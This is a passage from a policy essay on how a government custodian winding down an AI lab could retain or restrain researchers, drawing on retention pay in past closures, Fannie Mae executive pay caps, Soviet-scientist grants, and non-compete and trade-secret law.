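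The firm staggered the dates. Sixteen employees would get two extra weeks' pay for staying until the end of August, seven would get three weeks' for staying until the end of September, and eighteen would get eight weeks' for staying until the end of November. The court considered, among other things, whether the awards would keep people for long enough, were affordable for the firm, and discriminated unfairly. The US Trustee asked why a closing law firm still needed a director of procurement. No creditor objected, and Glenn approved the awards.

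He refused one request, for a $100,000 fund that the managers could hand out at their discretion, because they had offered no clear criteria for spending it. A custodian at an AI lab would probably want a similar fund, since it would keep discovering that little-known engineers were indispensable. Under this approach, it would need to write down its criteria for awarding the money in advance.

The timing is more worrying than the refusal. The firm had lost nearly half the people it wanted to keep before a judge ruled on retention pay. The FDIC, by contrast, made its offer on the day it took over the bank.

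#### Paying for results

Companies can avoid the strictest rules by paying insiders for a result instead of for staying. Whiteford quotes a judge who approved such a plan in January 2006 because the payments depended on selling the company at a good price. The judge noted that executives would get nothing if the sale raised too little, however long they stayed. Judges do check that the target is genuine. In 2012 a court rejected an incentive plan for executives at a bankrupt maker of business jets because the minimum target was so low that the plan amounted to pay for staying.

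Dewey & LeBoeuf used a plan of this type alongside its retention awards, although the recipients were not insiders. Three employees who handled billing could share up to $250,000, depending on how much the firm collected from clients beyond the first $25 million.

This seems promising for an AI lab, since much of a wind-down consists of definite tasks. A custodian could pay a team when it had traced every copy of the weights, or when it had moved the last customer to another service. But tracing copies is harder to check than money collected from clients. An official who could not tell whether the engineers had found every copy would have to take their word for it, and the engineers would earn a bonus by saying they had.

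### Diablo Canyon

Both of these closures were short, but a nuclear power plant takes years to close and must keep enough qualified staff until the last day. In 2016 the utility PG&E decided to retire Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California, when the operating licences of the plant's two reactors ran out in 2024 and 2025. PG&E asked the state's utility regulator to let it charge customers for a retention programme worth 25% of employees' base pay.

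The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, agreed to a smaller sum, $211.3 million (*CPUC Approves Retirement of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant*, 2018). IBEW 1245, one of the plant's unions, told members in *CPUC Revised Proposed Decision on the PG&E Joint Proposal* (2018) that this capped the annual payment at 15% of pay, and called the news disappointing.

The California Legislature then overruled the regulator. In September 2018 it passed *Senate Bill No. 1090* (2018), which gave the plant's safe operation until its retirement as a reason for keeping skilled staff. The resulting statute, *Public Utilities Code section 712.7* (Public.Law), required "full funding" of the programme. The regulator approved $352.1 million that December, and the rate went back to 25%.

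The programme ran in two stages, from September 2016 to August 2020 and from then to August 2023, with a separate agreement for each. PG&E's testimony to the regulator, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023), reported that more than 90% of eligible employees had completed the first agreement and nearly 97% were taking part in the second. Approval came so late that the company paid nothing in 2017 and made two years' payments together in 2018.

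PG&E gave these impressive figures while it was asking for more money, and there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have stayed for 15%, or for nothing. Almost a quarter of the staff (282 of 1,217) were eligible to retire in 2023, and their alternative to staying was often to stop work altogether. AI researchers are mostly much younger and have more job options.

The table compares the rates in the three closures. For Dewey & LeBoeuf, it counts the weeks from the court hearing.

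| Employer | Length of stay | Extra pay as a share of normal pay over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 45 days | 50% |
| Dewey & LeBoeuf | About 5 to 18 weeks | About 31% to 44% |
| Diablo Canyon | 7 years, in two stages | 25% |

None of these rates would match a rival's offer to double someone's salary, and leading AI researchers can often get far more than double. The rates appear to have kept staff whose outside offers were close to what they already earned.

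#### When the closing date moved

Diablo Canyon did not close. In September 2022, California was worried about electricity supplies and passed a law that made about five more years of operation possible. PG&E's *State Coastal Commission Approves Diablo Canyon Certification* dates the start of extended operations to November 2024 for one reactor and August 2025 for the other, a day after the second reactor was due to shut down.

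PG&E asked for another $407.1 million to keep the staff until 2030, again at 25% of base pay, or about $41,000 per employee in 2024. PG&E split the period into four shorter commitments of 16, 12, 36 and 22 months. In 2024 the regulator accepted a settlement that saved customers $17 million compared with the original request, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Intervenor Compensation Claim of Community Legal Services*. If PG&E spends everything, keeping the plant's staff from 2016 to 2030 will have cost more than $700 million.

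The terms PG&E proposed for the longer commitments are worth copying. It would pay each year's award the following spring, but anyone who left before the end of the commitment would have to return every payment made during it. For example, an employee on a flat salary of $200,000 who signed up for 2026 to 2028 and left in November 2028 would return $100,000 for the first two years and lose $50,000 for the third. The annual payments reward her during the commitment, and the repayment clause makes leaving more expensive each year. However, a custodian would have to be able to recover the money, and a competitor determined to hire her could cover the $150,000.

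Retention pay can also make a closure easier to reverse, which would be a problem in an AI wind-down. The retention programme had kept a trained workforce in place for a planned closure, and this made it easier for California to cancel the closure. That was good for a state short of electricity. But a custodian that kept a lab's whole research team together for two years would give the next government a lab it could restart. Staggered dates like Dewey & LeBoeuf's would reduce this risk, since the custodian could release each group when it had finished its part of the work.

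### Executive pay at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Since 2008, the FHFA has had to retain executives at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without knowing when the conservatorships will end. It has done so under pay limits that Congress imposed because taxpayers backed both companies.

Since April 2012, the federal STOCK Act has banned bonuses for senior executives at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while the companies are in conservatorship. Congress did not define "bonus". The FHFA takes it to mean a discretionary reward for past work, with the details decided afterwards, so pay that depends on goals set in advance is allowed. *FHFA's Review of Fannie Mae's Compensation Proposals Based on Executive Performance* (Dixon, 2025) describes the resulting pay structure. Base salary and part of a deferred salary make up 70% of an executive's total pay. Another 15% depends on the FHFA's rating of the company,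 and the last 15% on the executive's own performance.

In 2015 the FHFA's director set the chief executives' target pay at $4 million a year, saying this would help keep them and make succession planning more reliable. Congress cancelled the increase within months and capped their pay at $600,000.

In 2018, Freddie Mac's board was afraid of losing the executive who ran its apartment-building loan business for $2.75 million a year. The cap did not apply to him. The board proposed a new post for him as the chief executive's understudy, at $3.25 million, and the FHFA agreed. Freddie Mac had managed without such a post for ten years. The FHFA Office of Inspector General calculated in 2019 that the company was now paying $3.85 million for the same duties that had cost $600,000, and found that the FHFA's approval had acted to circumvent the cap. It recommended that the agency reconsider the salary,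 but the agency declined.

The same man, who had said he would leave if the board passed him over, then accepted the top job at $600,000, a pay cut of more than 80%. He evidently valued the post itself highly, whether for its standing or for what it might lead to. A custodian closing an AI lab has no such post to offer and would have to make up the difference in money.

The FHFA has since extended the restraint to other executives. A 2022 directive limited base salaries for all executive officers to $600,000 and generally allowed the companies to aim for total pay between the 25th and 50th percentiles of the market. A typical executive at either company could therefore expect to earn more elsewhere, and the difference is the (*v* − *w*) in the inequality above.

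#### A retention award in name only

Retention awards remained legal, and in 2021 the FHFA's leadership misused one. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Administrative Inquiry into a Whistleblower Complaint* (2022) describes the case without naming the Fannie Mae executive involved.

The FHFA's director and his chief of staff wanted to reward this executive for past work and to correct what they saw as low pay compared with a counterpart at Freddie Mac. The director also valued the executive's candour and willingness to carry out the agency's policies. Fannie Mae's chief executive resisted at first because he thought the executive's pay was already appropriate. When the agency persisted, Fannie Mae chose to call the payment a retention award because it was about to submit others. Its personnel staff suggested $100,000, but the FHFA wanted $250,000, and the board approved that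 amount.

The agency's official memorandum justified the award as a way to keep the executive until the end of 2021, but the director later admitted that this had not been his reason. The inspectors concluded that the award was "a retention award in name only" and looked like the kind of bonus Congress had banned. Fannie Mae had not paid the award when they reported in January 2022.

Until then, the FHFA had approved retention awards because someone might be thinking of leaving, which it called "flight risk", or because a person in a vital job would be hard to replace, which it called "affordability risk". After the inquiry, it wrote down a procedure. The companies now have to explain, among other things, why the employee might leave, how keeping them would help, and how they arrived at the amount and period of the award.

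Phillips and Van Horn (2025), in *FHFA Followed Its Procedure for Reviewing Enterprise Employee Retention Award Proposals*, checked how FHFA reviewed these proposals over the two years to September 2024, when the companies made three. Fannie Mae alone had made 46 in 2020 and 2021, though only three of those were for senior executives. The inspectors did not examine why the number fell.

The FHFA approved one of the three requests, but the executive left before receiving any of the money. The agency asked Freddie Mac to withdraw the other two. One lacked six of the seven items the procedure required. In the other, Freddie Mac argued that an executive might leave because he had missed a promotion, but almost three months later he was still at the company and had not said he wanted to leave.

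### What limits would suit a lab

Employees can easily hint that they might leave, and employers struggle to tell who means it. Suppose a custodian pays 100 engineers $100,000 each to stay, and 80 of them would have stayed anyway. It has spent $10 million to keep 20 people, or $500,000 each. Freddie Mac's disappointed executive would have been one of the 80. Without limits, the money also tends to go to the people with the most influence over the awards, including people who helped cause the trouble. A custodian can also use awards to buy obedience, which is roughly what the FHFA's director was doing in 2021.

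But the limits also have drawbacks, some of which defeat their purpose. The $600,000 cap saved Freddie Mac little in the year it paid two people to share one job. Approval also takes time, and Dewey & LeBoeuf's staff left without waiting for it.

Rules that require reasons have worked better than rules that fix amounts. The FHFA's procedure stopped two weak proposals without forbidding strong ones, whereas under section 503(c) the size of a receptionist's award would determine what a company may pay an officer. For an AI lab, Congress could set a total budget for retention pay and let the custodian make one standard offer to all staff on the first day, without prior approval. Individual awards after that would need a written justification. The money could sit in a separate account from the start, so employees would not have to trust a future official to pay them.

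The written justification would also need to cover where the employee would go if they left, which the FHFA's procedure does not require. A lab's custodian might have no work for a researcher and still want to keep them from joining a competitor. A retention award can do this only by paying the researcher to stay on without work, and only until the award falls due.

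## Which AI researchers a wind-down would want to keep, and what it would cost

A key employee at a closing lab may be someone whose work the custodian needs or someone a competitor would gain from hiring. In most business closures, only the first kind matters. A bankrupt law firm's creditors, for example, need its billing clerks to collect the unpaid bills before leaving, but do not care where the clerks go next.

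### Staff who close the lab and staff a rival wants

Consider four invented employees.

A security engineer decides who can open the model weight files and keeps the records of past copies. The custodian needs her from the first hour until it has accounted for every copy. A rival would have little reason to recruit her in particular, because it could hire a good security engineer from a bank.

A service engineer keeps the lab's models and servers running for paying customers, including a hospital group that uses a model to sort patient records. The custodian needs him until the last customer has moved to another supplier. He could help a rival serve its models more cheaply, but he would not help it build more capable ones.

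A training lead designs the lab's largest training runs. She picks the size of the model and the mix of data, and she decides what to do when a run on tens of thousands of chips goes wrong after several weeks. The custodian would need her for perhaps two weeks, to stop the current runs and explain the records, and would then have no work for her. A rival that hired her would learn which of the lab's unpublished experiments worked and which failed, and the failures would be just as useful to know about.

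Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and train them to refuse harmful requests. The custodian would need these researchers because its own officials could not judge how dangerous the remaining models are. The researchers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Labs use the same method to make models better at mathematics and programming, so a rival would want to hire these researchers too.

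The split works well for three of the four but fails for the safety researcher, who is a key employee for both reasons. Who counts as key also changes with time. The service engineer stops mattering when the last customer leaves, but the training lead matters until other people's research has overtaken what she knows.

Pay is a poor guide to who is needed for a wind-down. It reflects what a researcher would add to a competitor, so the training lead may earn many times what the security engineer does. A custodian that gave its largest awards to the best-paid staff would spend most of the money on people it has no work for, and might lose the one person who knows where the copies of the model weights are.

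The two groups also need different contracts. A retention award suits the security engineer, whose task has a definite end. It makes little sense for the training lead, because the custodian would be paying her to abstain from a certain kind of work, wherever she is and probably for longer than the lab will exist.

### What holds researchers at a lab now

Labs seldom publish what individual researchers earn, so the amounts here are assumptions. Suppose the lab pays a researcher a salary of $400,000 and, when she joined, promised her shares then worth $3.2 million. She receives a quarter of the shares each year for four years. The shares she has not yet received are her unvested equity, which she loses if she resigns.

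Suppose the share price has doubled since she joined. Her yearly instalment is worth $1.6 million and her total pay is $2 million a year. If she resigned after the first year, she would give up $4.8 million. A rival that wants to hire her has to replace some of that money, usually with its own shares or a signing bonus. Her employer can respond with a one-off retention grant, also paid in instalments, and then the next rival has to offer more.

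Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI was doing in November 2023, or lists on a stock exchange. A sale a few months away gives them a strong reason to stay. Afterwards they have cash, and some no longer need a job. A custodian would therefore find it harder to retain staff with money just after a large sale than just before one.

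A takeover would destroy most of the value of unvested equity, because investors buy an AI lab's shares mainly in the hope of profits from later models, and the custodian's job would be to prevent those models. The custodian also could not raise much by selling the existing weights if the law forbade their sale to another lab. Any remaining money would go to creditors before shareholders.

An employee who already owned shares might join other shareholders in suing for compensation. Her claim to unvested shares would be weaker, since the company had promised them only if she kept working there. Much would depend on her contract and the statute.

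A rival's offer of $2 million would match what the researcher in this example earned before the takeover, but would be five times her pay afterwards.

To keep researchers, the government could promise to replace their lost shares with cash at a fixed valuation, paid on the original dates, provided they kept to the custodian's terms. Paying the whole sum at once would be fairer in one respect, since they could not lose it later, but it would give them no reason to stay. The valuation would be a problem under either arrangement, because taxpayers would be paying a price that investors had set when they expected the lab to build models the government had just forbidden.

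### A costing

At Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC offered staff an extra 50% of their salary for 45 days. The same premium would come to about $25,000 for a researcher earning $400,000 a year. For 300 researchers, an assumed number, it would cost $7.4 million, which is trivial for a government.

A whole year would be much harder. Suppose the custodian then moves the researchers to a state salary of $250,000 and has to make up the difference between that and whatever a rival offers. All the figures in the table are assumptions or are calculated from them.

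| Rival's offer, total pay for a year | Gap above the state salary | Cost of the gap for 300 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $750,000 | $225 million |
| $2 million | $1.75 million | $525 million |
| $5 million | $4.75 million | $1.43 billion |

In the middle row, the gap per person is 70 times the FDIC's premium. This is partly because the gap covers a year and the premium covers only 45 days, but even a full year of the premium would come to $200,000, about a ninth of the gap. If the researchers saw a one-in-three chance that the government would break its promise, the $525 million would have to rise to about $790 million.

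These totals hold only if a rival wants all 300, which is unlikely. If 50 of them are training specialists with offers of $2 million each, and the other 250 could earn their old salary of $400,000 elsewhere, the gap is $87.5 million for the 50 and $37.5 million for the rest. The total of $125 million is less than a quarter of the figure in the table, so a custodian would save a great deal by knowing who its training specialists are.

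A rival can push the cost back up. It might need only ten of the 50 specialists, and offering them $10 million each would cost it $100 million. A custodian that did not know which ten would have to offer all 50 the same amount, at a cost of nearly $490 million above their state salaries. It could instead match each offer as it appeared, but then every specialist would have a reason to seek one.

A government could afford such sums but would find them hard to defend politically. A researcher on $2 million would earn more than three times what Congress allows the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and many voters would see the payment as a reward for building something dangerous.

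A nationwide halt to large training runs would lower the cost, because most of the bidders in this example would then have no use for a training lead.

### The July 2026 employee letter

Researchers also care about more than money, and some worry about where their work is leading. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

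The signers believed that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

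The more than a thousand signers would not necessarily help a custodian wind down their own labs. They asked only for the means to slow development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

The signers also wrote that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is why they wanted an international effort. That reasoning counts against taking over a single lab. If the government closed one lab while its rivals kept going, a researcher there who had signed the statement could join a rival without contradicting herself.

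They also disagreed about the role of government. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new instruments would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

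Employees who signed the call for a slowdown gave up little by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea in statements that Gold (2026) quoted in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, so signatories at either company were publicly agreeing with their employer. Under a custodian, the same employees would lose most of their shares and work for officials who had removed their managers.

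The letter is still useful evidence that many senior researchers accept that their field should move more slowly in some circumstances. Some of them would probably take less money to help with a slowdown that they thought was fair and that applied to everyone. A custodian would have to ask to find out which ones, since it could not tell from a signature on what terms a person would stay.

The custodian could also offer people who care more about research than pay the chance to do safety research on the lab's existing models. The lab would still have its computers, and safety researchers have plenty of questions to study on those models. A training lead might accept that work for a while. Western governments made a similar offer to Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

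### The International Science and Technology Center

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of the scientists who had designed its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost much of their pay. Western governments feared these scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which would pay the scientists to do civilian research at home.

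Alessi and Lehman (1998), two of the centre's supporters, wrote in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* that the centre opened only in March 1994 because Russia's parliament refused to consider the agreement. A sister centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

#### How the grants worked

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) has the fullest account of the procedure. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, investigates federal spending for Congress.

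A team of scientists proposed a project through its institute, and their government had to approve the proposal and certify their weapons experience. American reviewers then checked whether the science was sound and whether the results could help anyone make weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted at least half of each team to be senior weapons scientists.

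The centre checked the team's financial reports every quarter and paid the money straight into the scientists' personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Projects included work on cancer drugs, environmental clean-up and nuclear reactor safety.

By 2012 the centre had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. That is less than $12,000 per participant over 18 years, including equipment. In the costing above, the gap between a $2 million offer and a state salary is about 150 times that amount, for one researcher for one year. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives later totals of more than $1.6 billion in funding and more than 80,000 scientists.

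The grants could be small because the scientists had little other income. Twenty dollars a day was five times the average wage, and most of the scientists would have preferred to stay in Russia anyway. A custodian for an AI lab could not count on either advantage. Its researchers would have excellent job offers, some from companies in the same city.

#### What the scientists gave up

The grants paid scientists not to do weapons work only in a loose sense. The donors hoped that a scientist with a decent income would not go to Iran, but GAO found that the project agreements did not stop scientists from continuing other research for their institutes. In Russia this could include nuclear weapons research.

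Many of the grants were also part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less, and nearly half for 50 days or less. Auditors could check the scientists' work on the project but not what they did on other days. The centre's officials had already conceded in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) that the grants did not necessarily support everyone full-time.

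The donors could tolerate a physicist spending half the year on nuclear weapons in Sarov because Russia already had them and his work changed little. But an AI custodian would gain nothing by paying a training lead who spent her free days advising a rival. Her contract would have to forbid the work itself, not just a change of employer.

An AI researcher would not have to move, either, since she could pass on a good deal of what she knows in a few video calls. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noticed that weapons knowledge was increasingly leaving the former Soviet states through foreigners who came there to study, and in 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

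### Ball and Gerber's survey

It is hard to tell whether the grants kept anyone from leaving, because nobody knows what the scientists would have done without them. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, tried to find out by surveying 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and published the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

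The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a December 2004 lecture in which Ball explained the survey's design. The respondents worked at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. The questions included whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.

About a fifth said they would, including 12% of people with Western grants and 25% of everyone else. Each group made up half the sample, so these rates average 18.5%. Ball gave 21% for the whole sample, so at least one of the published figures is probably imprecise. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons work made no difference.

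Ball concluded that "the programs work". The survey partly supports her conclusion, but it has three weaknesses. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question the scientists there who knew most about nuclear weapons. The ISTC programme paid for the survey. Finally, some people who said they would consider a move may never make one, while others may have hidden their interest in North Korea from researchers with American backing.

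The comparison between the groups is also flawed because the grants were not assigned at random. A scientist who wins a Western grant may speak better English, have friends abroad and feel warmer towards the West, and so might have turned down Iran even without the grant.

One result partly answers this objection. In a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber reported that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to leave. If the effect came only from the talent or energy needed to win a grant, winners of Russian grants should have shown it too. However, the Russian grants may have been smaller. Contact with Western colleagues may also have mattered as much as the money, in which case a custodian should offer its researchers interesting work and good colleagues as well as pay.

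Even on Ball and Gerber's figures, 12% of grant recipients would have considered going. That could be a success for a programme meant to prevent a mass departure. Alessi and Lehman called the centre a "safety valve" and admitted that some people would leave whatever it did. But if 12% of 50 training specialists left for the same rival, six people would arrive there together. The Russian rate is not a forecast for AI researchers, but a programme that persuades most people to stay can still fail if a handful are enough to restart the work.

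Age may also matter. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* used a survey of 602 Russian scientists and found that the younger ones were more likely to put individual norms ahead of social ones when considering a scientist's responsibilities. Most AI researchers are also young, but they grew up in very different circumstances.

### Objections to the grants

#### The wrong scientists

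Critics said much of the money went to people who were not dangerous. The State Department could not check the scientists' weapons experience for itself and relied on their governments' word. Four biological institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach the people there.

The evidence is worse for the US Department of Energy's sister programme. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects, which had paid about 6,450 scientists. More than half of the scientists claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons.

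In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner traced the problem to how officials measured success. She argued that lasting civilian jobs were hard to create, so the programmes counted the scientists they had "engaged" instead. Younger scientists with useful skills were easier to engage than the older weapons designers the programmes were meant for. Many of them expected to stay in Russia's weapons complex anyway.

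Alessi and Lehman reasonably defended the ISTC's choice to welcome some scientists without a weapons background, arguing that a weapons designer who moves into an unfamiliar civilian field needs colleagues who already know it.

A custodian could easily repeat the mistake. It would have to ask the lab's managers which researchers know how to carry out large training runs, and the managers might put their friends on the list. If Congress judged the custodian by how many researchers it had signed up, the custodian would do better to enrol 300 people who had no plans to leave than to spend months talking 20 others out of leaving.

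#### Support for weapons institutes

Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that whatever good the programme did, "it probably undid by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes" (*Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, 2011). Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that money from the Energy Department's programme helped them recruit younger scientists and keep their laboratories open, which gives his view some support.

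Two Harvard researchers defended the centre in the same newspaper article. Matthew Bunn said it had been "a lifeline in the 1990s" for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their services. Kevin Ryan, a retired general, accepted that Western money might have helped Russia's military institutes but thought the institutes were a small threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea.

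Their argument depends on the donors having worried more about a new nuclear state than about a slightly stronger Russia. The donors could therefore accept some help to Russian institutes. In an AI wind-down, the government wants to close the lab itself, so money that kept it running would be a failure. The custodian could avoid this by paying researchers as individuals and moving them to universities or public laboratories, away from their old team and its computers.

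#### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when protection against a risk encourages people to take more of it. Some American critics feared that Western money for Russian scientists let Russia spend more of its own on rebuilding its armed forces. Congress was angry to learn in 2008 that some of the institutes receiving American money were working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Weiner thought that critics exaggerated in claiming that the United States was funding an Iranian weapons programme.

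Paying people because they could do harm may also encourage others to acquire the same dangerous skills. This was not much of a worry with the Soviet scientists, who had learned to make weapons long before anyone offered them grants. But if Congress spent a year debating a law that paid specialists in model training not to work, other engineers would have a year to join training teams in order to qualify. The law would need to limit payments to people who held such jobs before the debate began.

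#### When to stop paying

Some of the people involved thought the programmes for Soviet scientists went on longer than necessary. By 2007 a senior Russian official had told GAO that Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk, yet the Energy Department had no plan for ending its programme and had extended it to Iraq and Libya. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC and did so in 2015, when the ISTC moved its head office to Astana, Kazakhstan.

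A law on AI labs would have to say when paid abstention ends. If other labs keep working, a training lead's knowledge may be out of date within a few years, and the custodian could then stop paying her. If every lab has stopped, fewer employers will try to hire her, so she will cost less each year, but her knowledge will stay valuable for much longer because nobody will have overtaken it.

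## Whether the law can stop a researcher from leaving

Money may not hold a training specialist whom a rival wants badly enough. A government would then ask whether it could simply forbid her to go. There is a short argument that taking over the lab would not help:

1. A custodian gets the rights that the firm had.
2. A firm has almost no right to hold an employee who wants to resign, or to keep her from working for a rival.
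3. Therefore, custody of a lab gives the state almost no power to stop its researchers from leaving.

The argument works well for a lab in California, where most of the leading US companies are based. It is weaker for one in London, where employers have more rights over former staff. It also leaves out powers a state has apart from custody, such as the power to make information secret.

### Compelled work

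American and English courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts, though an engineer who leaves halfway through a two-year contract may owe her employer damages. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 also prohibits involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime.

The Supreme Court applied the Thirteenth Amendment to an ordinary farm job in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Bailey had taken a $15 advance on a year's contract and left after about a month without repaying it. Alabama law treated this as evidence that he had intended fraud from the start, and a jury convicted him. The Court struck down the law because it effectively punished people for leaving a job. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a similar Florida law and said that a worker's main defence against bad pay and bad treatment is the freedom to change employers.

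Under these cases, a custodian could copy PG&E's clause requiring staff who leave early to return retention pay, because the money would be an ordinary debt. But Congress could not make it a crime to leave without paying the money back.

Employees who resign together have some protection too. Title 29 of the U.S. Code bars a federal court hearing a dispute between an employer and its staff over terms of employment from forbidding anyone to quit, "whether singly or in concert". A custodian that cut researchers' pay and then sued to prevent a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would probably lose on this ground alone.

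### Non-compete clauses

In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge ordered an opera singer not to sing for a rival theatre, though he could not make her sing for the one that had hired her. Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months and nowhere else, but then accepted a better offer from Covent Garden.

An order like that would suit a custodian that wants to keep a training lead away from competitors. However, Wagner had promised to serve for a fixed season that was not yet over. Most American employees have no fixed term and can end their contracts by resigning. To restrict them after they leave, an employer needs a non-compete clause, which temporarily bars a former employee from working for a rival or starting one.

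Section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, including non-compete clauses in employment, "no matter how narrowly tailored". Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has extended the rule to clauses signed in other states, and an employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. A year later no California appeal court had ruled on the new section, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so its reach outside the state was still uncertain. A custodian that reminded a departing researcher in writing of her non-compete clause might be breaking the law, unless Congress had exempted the custodian.

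California makes an exception for people who sell a business. A founder who sells all her shares may promise the buyer not to compete, but the promise binds her only while the buyer carries on a similar business in the area. The exception may therefore be of little use to a government that buys out a lab, because the custodian's job would be to stop the business.

Other states enforce non-compete clauses to varying degrees. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have banned almost all of them nationwide. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have extinguished thirty million existing contracts. A federal court found that the FTC had no authority to make the rule. The FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, and in February 2026 it removed the ban from the Code of Federal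 Regulations through *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026).

If the FTC needed clearer authority from Congress for its rule freeing workers from non-compete clauses, an agency acting as custodian could hardly impose such clauses on researchers by regulation.

#### Paid non-competes in London

English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. According to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025), London-based Google DeepMind uses such clauses to keep some UK staff from taking other jobs for up to a year after they stop work, while Google continues to pay them, an arrangement known as garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, had drawn attention to the practice. Google responded that its terms were in line with the market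 and that it used them selectively.

A similar power would save a custodian a lot of money. On the assumptions used earlier, matching rivals' offers of $2 million to 50 training specialists would cost $100 million a year. Paying the same 50 people their old salaries of $400,000 to sit out the year would cost $20 million.

But it would only delay them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months. Anthropic had hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. So DeepMind still loses many specialists to direct competitors, despite Google's money and at least some paid non-competes. The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide and do not separate the people who had to wait from those who did not, so they cannot show how much difference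 the clauses make.

A custodian might also find the clauses harder to enforce than Google does. They exist to protect a business, and a lab that will never build another model has little business to protect. If the custodian stopped the payments to save money, it would probably free the researcher altogether, because under English law an employer that seriously breaches the contract can no longer enforce the clause.

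### Trade secrets

A researcher who changes jobs must still keep her old employer's secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret to include technical information "whether tangible or intangible", as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A training method that exists only in someone's memory can therefore qualify. Closing the lab would not end the protection, since the method would still be valuable to a rival.

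The Act also applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are. An American engineer who moved to a lab in Singapore would still be covered, although a court might struggle to enforce a judgment there.

#### Barring a disclosure and barring a job

*18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* allows courts to issue orders against "actual or threatened misappropriation" of a trade secret, but those orders may not prevent anyone from taking a job. A court can place conditions on the job, but it must base them on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not "merely on the information the person knows". It must also respect state laws, such as California's, that protect people's freedom to practise their trade.

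Suppose a training lead knows how her old lab kept its largest training run from failing. A court could let her join a rival but forbid her to use or reveal that method, or it could bar her from taking the job at all. Employers prefer to bar the job because they can easily find out whether she has taken it. A breach of the narrower order is harder to detect. Nobody outside the rival can see why she chose one mixture of training data over another, and she may not know herself whether the idea came from a secret experiment or from ten years of experience.

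Some courts have applied the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets an employer keep a departing employee out of a new job without proof that they have taken or threatened to use any secret. The reasoning is that the new work would inevitably make them rely on what they know. Sheppard Mullin, a law firm, traces the doctrine to *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), about a Pepsi executive who went to Quaker Oats.

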